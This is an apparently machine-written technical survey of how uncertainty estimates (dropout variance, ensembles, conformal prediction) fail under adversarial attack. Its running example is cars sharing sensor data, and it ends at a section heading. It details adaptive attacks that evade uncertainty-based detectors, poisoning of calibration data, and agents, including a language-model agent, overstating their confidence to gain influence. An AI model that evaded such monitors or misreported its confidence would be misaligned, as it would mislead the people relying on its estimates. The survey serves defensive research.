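# Uncertainty estimates under adversarial attack in multi-agent systems

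## What an uncertainty estimate measures and which data it takes on trust

Uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how wrong a prediction may be. The estimate can be a number, an interval or a set of possible answers, and a person or another machine uses it to decide whether to rely on the prediction. Most estimation methods assume that nobody has tampered with the data. Adversarial machine learning studies what happens when somebody tampers with it on purpose. Both fields are relevant to multi-agent systems, where vehicles, sensors or programs exchange data and some of them may send deliberately falsified data.

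Suppose a car is waiting to turn at a junction where a parked lorry hides the road to its left. A second car, beyond the lorry, has a clear view and transmits data from its sensors. The first car merges this with its own data, which engineers call collaborative perception. *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that vehicles can share raw sensor readings, features (the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from the readings) or finished detections. The merged system then outputs "no pedestrian" with low uncertainty, and the first car has to decide whether to go, but that uncertainty was calculated partly from the second car's data.

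A prediction can be uncertain in two ways even when no one has falsified the data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten mark that could be the digit 5 or the letter S. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and the paper's example is a novice judging by appearance whether a mushroom is poisonous. More training data would help the novice but would not make the mark clearer. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) adds that a model that tracks only aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs unlike its training data. For the car, rain on a sensor causes aleatoric uncertainty, and an unfamiliar type of vehicle causes epistemic uncertainty. Much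 of the difficulty is that a deliberate lie from the second car fits neither category.

### How the main estimators work

A classifier outputs numbers that resemble probabilities because its last step, the softmax, rescales raw scores so that they are positive and add up to one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* against reading these numbers as confidence, because the softmax can return an unjustified probability of 1 for an input far from all the training data. Stated confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predictions are right. Among all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a forecaster who gives heads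 a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but predicts the tosses no better than chance.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from a single trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training and run the same input through the network many times, so that each pass uses a slightly different network. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. They tested this on atmospheric carbon dioxide records from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the range of the data, the ordinary network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but the wide spread of the outputs indicated high uncertainty.

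Deep ensembles replace the single network with several. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five by default, all on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and to diverge far from the training data, where training did not push them toward the same answer. The ensemble's variance is the average noise variance its members predict plus the variance of their answers. For example, if five networks put a pedestrian at 20, 20, 21, 22 and 22 metres, each with a predicted noise variance of 1, their answers have a variance of 0.8 and the total is 1.8. If all five had answered 30 metres, the total would have fallen to 1, whether or not a pedestrian was there.

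Dropout and ensembles both multiply the computation needed. Gal and Ghahramani reply that the passes can run in parallel, so the answer takes no longer. Huang and colleagues nonetheless consider both methods impractical for time-critical tasks such as driving.

A cheaper option is to give the network a second output, or head, that predicts a variance σ² alongside the prediction ŷ. For each training example with true value y, training minimises

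(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a big error by shrinking the first term, but it raises the second term. Kendall and Gal stress that this requires no uncertainty labels, because the head learns σ² from the errors. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives a minimum at σ² = (y − ŷ)² for one input, and at the average squared error for many similar inputs. The head therefore outputs the typical size of the training error on inputs like the current one. It needs only one pass, but on its own it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty.

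None of these three comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a way to make any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, rigorous. Its most widely used form, split conformal prediction, goes as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model never saw in training (say 500) and choose an error rate α (say 10%).
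2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly. For a classifier the usual choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With these numbers it is the 451st smallest.
4. For a new input, output the set of all answers whose score would not exceed the threshold.

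If the threshold were 0.8, the set would contain every class with a probability of at least 0.2. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, is at least 90% on average and, if no scores are tied, at most 90.2%. For a quantity such as a distance, the same method gives an interval of ŷ plus or minus a multiple of the predicted σ, and the calibration data determine the multiple. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the sets may then be useless. It holds only on average, and with the simple score in step 2, coverage tends to be too low for hard groups of cases and too high for easy ones.

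The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration data and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so it lands at or below the 451st with probability 451/501, just over 90%. An attacker who alters only the new input breaks exchangeability, so this calculation no longer holds. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) therefore treats such attacks as a worst-case shift in the data.

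### Attacks, and how much the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction at will. The same altered images also tended to cause errors in other networks, even ones with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the weakness has persisted through a decade of work.

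The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker sets a limit ε on how much any pixel may change, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's loss (its measure of error), and moves every pixel a small step in that direction. The attacker then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it and repeats these steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, and took this as a reason to train against PGD.

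At each step of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current example and then adjusts the network to get the attacked version right. Training therefore minimises the worst loss within the attack's limit instead of the ordinary loss. This helped a good deal, but it needed larger networks. Mądry and colleagues' best model for handwritten digits kept over 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, while their best model for small colour photographs kept 46%. These figures are from 2017, but they show why an adversarially trained network should not be assumed to be safe.

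How strong a defence looks also depends on what the attacker knows about it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none and can perhaps only send queries. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but researchers study them to learn how a system performs in the worst case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified and with knowledge of it. This standard is hard to meet, and researchers often wrongly believe they have met it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive attacks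 on them, and concluded that such attacks are hard to automate and must be tailored to each defence.

Distributed computing uses a harsher threat model, the Byzantine agent, which can send any message, including different lies to different recipients. No bound ε limits how far its messages can deviate from the truth. A Byzantine car can invent a pedestrian and report it to one neighbour but not to another.

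### Why a chosen error differs from noise

An attack can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size, so an estimator that copes with noise may not cope with an attack. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus one, and each pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its pixel's weight, the changes all add up and the total moves by 100. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their largely linear behaviour is the main cause of their vulnerability to such attacks.

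Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on adversarial examples to smooth the predicted probabilities around each data point, rather than as a defence. They reasoned from the same contrast, that the loss is high in an adversarial direction but may not rise at all in a random one.

The variance head outputs the usual error for inputs that look like the current one, and the conformal threshold is a quantile of past errors. Both summarize past errors. Unlike sensor noise, an attacker searches for the one combination of 10,000 signs that would make the summary misleading.

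Epistemic estimates look more promising, since an attacked input is in some sense unfamiliar, but it also lies very close to a familiar one. An ensemble raises its estimate only if its members disagree, and an image altered to fool one network can also fool others. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* did not establish that the other networks give the same wrong answer, so the ensemble's members may still disagree, but it is not safe to count on that.

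### Four places where an adversary can enter

The simplest point of attack is the test input. The attacker perturbs the image or sensor reading that the model is about to process, without changing the model or its past data. This breaks the assumption that new inputs resemble those used to train and calibrate the system. In conformal prediction, this assumption is called exchangeability, and the coverage guarantee depends on it. The other estimators have no such guarantee, but they also need new inputs to resemble the earlier ones.

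A message from another agent is also an input to the receiver's model, but an attacker has more control over it than over a camera image. An attacker can alter the scene a camera records only to a limited extent, whereas the sender of a message chooses every number in it, and no human will check whether a block of shared features looks natural. A malicious message breaks the assumption that the sender observed what it transmits. Methods for combining sources can allow for a neighbour with a poor sensor, but they cannot so easily allow for one whose errors are chosen to do the receiver the most harm. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier uncertainty methods for collaborative detection often assumed that the shared data was trustworthy.

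An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the training or calibration data. NIST calls attacks during training "poisoning" and describes how attackers can insert or change training examples or, where many clients train one model together, send malicious updates to the server that combines them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later includes it in test inputs to trigger errors. The effect of corrupted calibration data is easier to trace because it all passes through one threshold. False high scores raise the threshold and enlarge the prediction sets, while false low scores lower it, so the sets begin to miss the true answer. Calibration assumes that the held-out examples fairly represent the model's errors. When they don't, every later estimate is affected, including those for honest inputs.

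Finally, an agent may lie about its own confidence. A sensor can send a correct reading with a false variance, and a language-model agent can call a guess 95% certain. Recipients commonly give more weight to reports with higher stated confidence, so an agent can gain influence by overstating its confidence without changing anything else it reports. The recipient wrongly assumes that the stated confidence comes from a measurement, when all it has is a number in the message. Checking that number requires either a record of how often the agent has been right or independent evidence about the same thing.

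A Byzantine agent can use several of these entries at once. The second car in the example could first contribute bad examples to a calibration set that both cars use, then send forged features along with a very small variance.

### Raising an alarm or widening the answer

Uncertainty estimates can also serve as a defence in two ways. The first is to raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds a set limit and refuse the input. Inputs built to cause wrong predictions should show high uncertainty, a rationale that Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* before testing its limits. The second is to widen the answer so that it stays correct under attack. Qian and Xing, for instance, deliberately attack the calibration examples, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets, to keep coverage near its target when the test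 inputs are also under attack.

An uncertainty estimate works as an alarm only while attacked inputs look more uncertain than clean ones, and an attacker can manipulate the estimate directly. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower the estimate so that a bad prediction goes unexamined, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it so that good predictions look unreliable. Neither needs to change the prediction. Someone must also be available to check the inputs that are flagged. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office, where a machine passes a letter to a clerk if its reading of the postcode is too uncertain, and the clerk has time to check it.

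Widening the prediction sets requires a bound on how far the attacker can move an input or how many participants are dishonest, but nobody has to recognise the attack. If the bound is too small, coverage falls short of the intended level. Larger bounds produce larger sets, which in the limit include every possible answer and so are useless, even though they always contain the correct one.

At the junction, an alarm would make the first car discard the merged detection and edge forward using only its own blocked view. A widened answer of "pedestrian or empty road" would make the car wait. Waiting would defeat an attacker who wanted a collision, but not one who only wanted to hold up traffic.

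## Neural-network uncertainty as an attack detector, and attacks on the uncertainty itself

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) gave a geometric reason to expect higher uncertainty on attacked images. Very few of the possible grids of pixels look like a photograph or a handwritten digit, and researchers picture those few as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all images. An adversarial perturbation changes the pixels without changing what a person sees, so it should push the image off the surface, into a region where the network had no training data. A dropout network's predictions should vary more from pass to pass in that region.

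### Dropout variance as an alarm

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout left on. If f₁ to f_T are the lists of class probabilities from T passes, their measure of uncertainty is

U = (1/T) Σ ‖fₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ fₜ‖²,

which is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, added up over the classes. For example, if half the passes give (0.9, 0.1) for a two-class image and the other half give (0.5, 0.5), U is 0.08. If every pass gives the same output, U is zero, even if that output is wrong.

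They then attacked images that the network had classified correctly and checked whether U rose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, U rose in 83% of cases under an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed. When the same attack continued well past that point, U rose in only 4% of cases, so variance alone failed to detect the attack even though it was not designed to evade this measure. This was presumably because the image had moved so far into the wrong class's region that every pass gave the same wrong answer.

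A second measure made up for this. It estimated how densely training images of the predicted class surrounded the attacked image in the network's last hidden layer, and it fell in 99% of the cases where the attack overshot. A detector that combined both measures scored a random attacked image higher than a random clean or noisy one 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This figure is the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%. However, the detector had trained on examples of the same attacks it then had to detect.

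Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested both measures, along with eight other detectors, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They ran the variance detector on MNIST with 30 passes per image and flagged every image with U above 0.02. It caught 96% of the images produced by two older attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. (Ledda and colleagues, citing this result in 2023, misreported both the dataset, as CIFAR-10, and the rule, as rejecting images below the threshold.) Carlini and Wagner then used their own stronger attack, with an attacker who did not know about the detector. The detector still caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

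An attacker who knew about the detector did far better, but not on the first attempt. Carlini and Wagner first put U into a single objective that rewarded both a wrong label and a low variance. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. U depends on the network's final probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so the gradient search could not balance the two goals.

They then left U out of the objective. They drew a set of random dropout patterns, held them fixed, and searched for one change to the image that made all the resulting networks choose the same wrong class. If enough of these networks agree, new random ones very probably will too, so U stays low without the attacker computing it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to withstand an adaptive attack.

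The attack did need larger changes to the images. The average change on MNIST, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, close to the point where people start to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. The attack also worked without access to the defended network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained a second network on different data and attacked it instead, and 90% of the resulting MNIST images also worked against the original. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

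They called dropout variance the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The density measure did worse than dropout variance. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher density score than the originals, so it was useless there even against an attacker unaware of it.

### Would a better uncertainty estimate have held?

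A full Bayesian neural network would average its predictions over every setting of its weights, with settings counting more the more plausible the training data make them. Dropout approximates this average with little computation. The detector might therefore have failed because of the approximation, or because of the particular measure that Feinman and colleagues computed from it.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared two measures. The simpler one is the entropy of the average prediction, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. The other is mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

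I = H(average of the pₜ) − average of the H(pₜ).

Suppose half the passes give a picture a 99% chance of being a cat and the other half give it a 99% chance of being a dog. The average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64. If every pass gives 50–50 instead, the entropy is also 0.69 but the mutual information is zero. Mutual information measures disagreement between passes, which is epistemic uncertainty, and excludes ambiguity that appears in every pass. An unaltered image of a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 would therefore trigger a detector based on entropy but not one based on mutual information.

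They tested both on photographs of cats and dogs, using a large pretrained network with dropout in its retrained final layers. Against an iterative attack, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 and entropy had an AUC of 0.07. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the attacked images nearly always looked more certain than the clean ones. A defender could reverse the rule and flag images that look too certain, but an attacker who knew this could stop just past the decision boundary, where entropy is high. Mutual information was also a weak detector, and its AUC against a simpler one-step attack was only 0.56.

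An attacker can also exploit the fact that mutual information never exceeds entropy, which holds because the term the formula subtracts is never negative. In the cat and dog example, an attacker who drives the average prediction to 99% for the wrong animal also forces the mutual information below 0.06, however much the passes disagreed before. Smith and Gal state this bound and do not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence, but they interpret their results as showing that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. On this dataset, though, the iterative attack changed the label 90% of the time with dropout on and 76% with it off.

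The case for better inference rests on a proof. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, consider a continuous model that fits its training data perfectly, where no training image carries two different labels. The model must meet two conditions:

- Its output does not change under any transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways.
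- Its uncertainty is high for every input that lies far from all valid ones.

Near a training image or any transformed version of one, a continuous model's output can change only a little, so the model cannot switch to a confident wrong answer. Far from all of these images, the second condition makes the model uncertain, so it gives no confident answer. An adversarial example, as the paper defines it, requires a confident wrong answer, so none can occur in either region. The first condition excludes the trivial case of a model that has no adversarial examples because it rejects everything except its own training images.

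They illustrate this with an artificial task in which the model classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million such points and still found adversarial examples exactly on the spheres. If the model's design ignores rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify every other point correctly.

Dropout networks do not meet the second condition. Smith and Gal compressed handwritten digits into a two-dimensional map, turned points on the map back into images, and measured the network's uncertainty at each point. They found holes far from the training data, regions where the image was nonsense but the network still classified it confidently, in one case as a 2. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights closed some of the holes, but is not guaranteed to close them all. Gal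 and Smith got near-perfect uncertainty estimates on artificial digits from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that does not scale to large datasets. The first condition is also hard to meet. Rotation is the only change that matters for the spheres, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a street scene can change without affecting whether an object in it is a pedestrian.

A Gaussian process classifier is a Bayesian model that needs no dropout and gives smoother uncertainty estimates than a neural network. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported in *How Wrong Am I?* that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on such models rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. A year later, the same group searched for the smallest change to an input that gave the wrong class a confidence above 95% without raising the uncertainty above its level for the clean input (Grosse, Smith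 and colleagues, 2018, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*).

On small two-class tasks, such as telling a 3 from an 8, the search always produced a misclassified input, though the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty low required little extra change to the input. For 3 against 8, the average change was 0.029 without the uncertainty constraint and 0.030 with it. Bayesian neural networks given the same images often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When these networks misclassified images from a standard attack on an ordinary network, their uncertainty was high, which a detector based on uncertainty needs in order to flag the errors.

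A Gaussian process fitted to 750 examples is far from Gal and Smith's idealised model, so this result does not contradict their proof. But it suggests that replacing dropout with another Bayesian method is not enough on its own.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

These results could mean only that nobody had yet found the right measure of uncertainty. But Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason for doubt that applies to any rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others. He proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

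Assume that the model labels clean images correctly and the detector accepts them, and that the detector rejects every altered image within ε of a clean one that the model mislabels. Now consider a clean image that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2.

1. Search all images within ε/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one. The search must succeed, because the clean original is among them.
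2. Output the label of the accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 from the received one, which is at most ε/2 from the original, so it is within ε of the original. Since the detector accepted it, its label is correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so this is not a practical classifier, and the theorem does not rule out a good detector. Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. These detectors had probably not yet faced a strong enough attack, though some may be unrecognized breakthroughs.

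An uncertainty alarm that lets the system decline to answer therefore roughly doubles the size of change that a defence might withstand, but the problem remains difficult.

### Attacking the uncertainty and leaving the prediction alone

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), by Galil and El-Yaniv, considers an attacker who changes a classifier's confidence but not its predictions. The attackers described so far all wanted wrong predictions and lowered the uncertainty only to hide them. Here the target is a classifier that abstains when its confidence is too low. The attacker lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones, so the classifier abstains on inputs it would have got right and answers those it gets wrong. Anyone who monitors only the predicted labels sees nothing unusual. However, the attacker must know the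 correct labels to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence on each input.

Ledda and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023. Uncertainty has no true value to compare an estimate with, so they count an attack as successful if it breaks the statistical link between high uncertainty and error. For an uncertainty measure U and a size limit ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

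minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, and −1 gives an underconfidence attack. One example in the paper is a tool that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video. In bad light the count may be too low, and a wide interval would warn the police officers using the tool. An attacker who narrows the interval removes that warning without changing the count.

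Their 2023 experiments covered only two attacks, both designed to cause overconfidence. The minimum-variance attack minimises the variance across dropout passes or ensemble members, which Feinman and colleagues had used to detect attacks. The stabilising attack raises the average probability of whichever class the model already predicts. This also lowers the variance, because no probability can exceed one. If the passes average 0.999 for a class, nearly all of them must be close to one, and the variance of that probability cannot exceed 0.001. The stabilising attack also lowers the entropy, whereas the minimum-variance attack could in principle leave it high, with every pass giving the same 60–40 split between two classes.

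A third attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner, pushes the average toward the most likely wrong class. It has to move the input across the decision boundary, and the variance rises before it falls as it does so. An attacker who does not care about the label can skip that stage and use the whole budget to lower the uncertainty.

Ledda and colleagues ran these attacks with 150 steps of PGD against ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the maximum change to each pixel from 1/255 to 8/255 of the full brightness range. They compared ensembles of five networks, networks trained with dropout, and networks with dropout switched on only after training. The stabilising attack lowered both kinds of uncertainty more than the other two attacks did and left accuracy unchanged.

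At the largest budget, all the attacks reduced the ensembles' variance to about 10⁻⁶, and the variance of networks trained with dropout fell to about 10⁻⁴. Both figures are far below the 0.02 at which Carlini and Wagner's version of the detector flagged an attack, although that was a different network.

Ensembles did worse, which is surprising because they are widely regarded as the more accurate estimator. One likely reason is that an ensemble has only five members, so the attacker can optimise against all of them. Against dropout, the attacker has to find a change that works on networks that will be drawn at random later, which also made Carlini and Wagner's attack harder. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles would resist attack better, but they did not test this.

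They also tried an estimator that needs only one pass. It learns a central point for each class and uses an input's distance from the nearest one as its uncertainty. The attacker moves the input toward that point, and ten steps were enough. Even an attacker who wants a wrong label faces no trade-off with this estimator, because moving an input close to the wrong class's central point both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty.

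The most damaging result concerned unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 test images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes. The networks had never seen the CIFAR-100 classes and could not label them correctly, so a good estimator should reject those 900 images first. Without an attack, all the estimators did this reasonably well. As the attacker made larger changes to the unfamiliar images, the estimators became more certain about them and began to reject the familiar images first. If the order reversed completely, a system that discarded the most uncertain 40% of the mixture would lose all 600 familiar images and keep only those it could not classify.

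A smaller test targeted a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Such networks are normally uncertain along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly, and the minimum-variance attack was not very effective at lowering the uncertainty there. Pushing every pixel toward the most common class, usually the background, was more effective. This removed the objects and their edges from the output, so the uncertainty fell across the whole image. A car that received this output at a junction would have low uncertainty that the road was empty.

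The attacker had full knowledge of the network in all of these experiments. Ledda and colleagues did not study black-box attacks or test whether an attack on one estimator also works on another, and left both to future work.

### What adversarial training does for the estimate

Adversarial training was not designed to protect uncertainty estimates, so whether it would do so was an open question. Ledda and colleagues examined it in their 2024 paper, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. In a two-class problem, uncertainty is highest exactly on the decision boundary, so a network that resists being pushed to the boundary also resists the strongest underconfidence attack. Overconfidence attacks move an input away from the boundary, and resistance to wrong labels gives no obvious protection against that.

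For the other half they worked out what each kind of training converges to. Suppose that a fraction z of all inputs that look like x belong to class A. With enough data, ordinary training makes the network output z, which is perfectly calibrated. If an attacker can shift the output by up to β, the loss that adversarial training minimises for these inputs is

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

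where α is the network's output for class A on the clean input. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to one half than z is. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, for example, the network would output 0.74 where a calibrated one outputs 0.9, and its entropy would be 0.57 instead of 0.33. An adversarially trained network is therefore underconfident by design, and an overconfidence attack has further to push it before it looks certain.

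To test this, they took 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attack. Fifteen classified CIFAR-10 images, and eight classified images from ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes. They ran an overconfidence attack and an underconfidence attack on each of 8,000 test images per dataset. The underconfidence attack pushes the output toward equal probabilities for all classes. They call the gap between the lowest and highest entropy that the attacker can reach the uncertainty span. Any other attack on confidence, including Galil and El-Yaniv's, can only produce entropy values between those two limits.

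With ten classes, entropy cannot exceed about 2.3. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the average span ran from 0.34 for the best network to 0.92 for the worst, so an attacker could move the estimate across roughly 15% to 40% of its possible range. These figures exclude one network with a span of 0.15, because its design hides the gradients that the attack needs and Ledda and colleagues mark its score as unreliable. On ImageNet, at half that budget, the average spans covered about 20% to 33% of the possible range.

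Networks whose labels changed less often under attack tended to have smaller spans, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the network with the widest span kept 64% accuracy under attack, while the one with the narrowest reliable span kept 52%.

An attacker can hardly move an estimate with such a narrow span, but the estimate is badly wrong before any attack begins. On clean images, the network was right 86% of the time, but its confidence averaged roughly 47%, about 39 percentage points lower. An overconfidence attack only reduced the gap to 29 points. A designer could rescale the outputs to bring average confidence into line with accuracy, but this would probably also widen the range that the attacker can reach.

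The ImageNet results are similar. One ResNet was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, and an overconfidence attack left it 28 points overconfident, the worst result of the eight networks. The three other ResNets ended 12 to 20 points overconfident. Four larger, newer networks started out 16 to 19 points underconfident, and the attack left them close to calibrated or still slightly underconfident. Much of their protection seems to come from this initial underconfidence, which also makes their confidence estimates too low on clean images.

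Ledda and colleagues also repeated the test with unfamiliar images on six of the CIFAR-10 networks, mixing 800 CIFAR-100 images with 8,000 familiar ones. Before the attack, entropy separated them with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. At an attack budget of 8/255, five of the networks fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so its predictions were again more certain on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. They stress that most of the networks did not fail completely, unlike undefended ones in 2023. This is an improvement, but an AUC of 0.65 is still closer to chance (0.5) than to reliable detection.

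When handwritten digits replaced the CIFAR-100 images, five of the six networks did worse even without an attack, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.78. Digits should be easy to detect because they look nothing like photographs of lorries or frogs. Ledda and colleagues attribute the poor results to entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its prediction across the classes it knows and may stay low for an input that resembles none of them.

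They could test only entropy, because the robust networks available to them give a single fixed output, and the other measures compare outputs from several passes or ensemble members. Their experiments therefore do not show whether adversarial training would protect dropout variance or ensemble disagreement, the estimates that had collapsed in 2023. They caution that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches equilibrium, and that other attacks might work better than theirs. They conclude that existing robust models can replace a special defence. Others had already proposed two such defences, one that trains on examples with manipulated confidence and one that rescales low confidence scores afterwards. For future work, they suggest combining adversarial training with Bayesian neural networks.

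## Conformal prediction when test inputs are altered

Only experiments can show how far an attacker can shift uncertainty estimates based on dropout, ensembles or entropy. Conformal prediction, by contrast, has a proof of coverage, and an attack on the test input invalidates one identifiable step of that proof. Known methods repair that step but make the prediction sets larger.

### Where the proof needs exchangeability

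The coverage proof depends on the rank of the new score. A fixed function s(x, y) scores the calibration examples and the new input paired with its true answer. If all these examples are exchangeable, their scores are too, so the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold.

If an attacker replaces the test input x with an altered version x̃, the scores are no longer exchangeable. The attacker chose x̃ to make its score high, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the threshold is again the 451st smallest of 500 scores, and the attacker can raise the new score by the gap between the 401st and the 451st. The set then contains the true answer only when the clean score would have ranked 401st or lower, and coverage falls to about 80%.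 *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that coverage on CIFAR-10 drops drastically even when the change to the image is imperceptible.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds if an attacker has altered every calibration and test example in the same way, or a random selection of them.

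### A narrower interval around the wrong distance

In an invented example, a car's network outputs an estimate ŷ of the distance to the vehicle ahead and a predicted spread σ. The score is the error divided by the spread, |y − ŷ|/σ, where y is the true distance. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) uses this score for the same task. If calibration gives a threshold of 1.8, the interval is ŷ ± 1.8σ.

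On the clean image, the network outputs a distance of 20.0 m with a spread of 0.5 m. The interval runs from 19.1 to 20.9 m and contains the true distance, 20.2 m. An attacker then alters the image so that the network outputs 21.5 m with a spread of 0.3 m. The interval narrows from 1.8 m to 1.08 m and now runs from 20.96 to 22.04 m, so the true distance lies 0.76 m below its lower end. The score rises from 0.4 to 4.3, but the car cannot compute it without knowing the true distance.

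Suppose an engineer can show that no attacker can move the output by more than 1.5 m or the spread by more than 0.2 m. The car receives 21.5 and 0.3 and does not know whether an attack has taken place. The clean output could have been anything from 20.0 to 23.0 m, and the clean spread could have been as high as 0.5 m. An interval that contains every clean interval consistent with this is

21.5 ± (1.5 + 1.8 × 0.5) = 21.5 ± 2.4,

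or 19.1 to 23.9 m. It contains the true distance again, but it is 4.8 m wide.

The car's interval is also wider when nobody is attacking. For the clean outputs of 20.0 and 0.5, the car has to allow for a true spread of up to 0.7, and the interval becomes 20.0 ± 2.76 m, which is 5.52 m wide, or about three times the width of the ordinary interval.

### Bounding the score instead of trusting it

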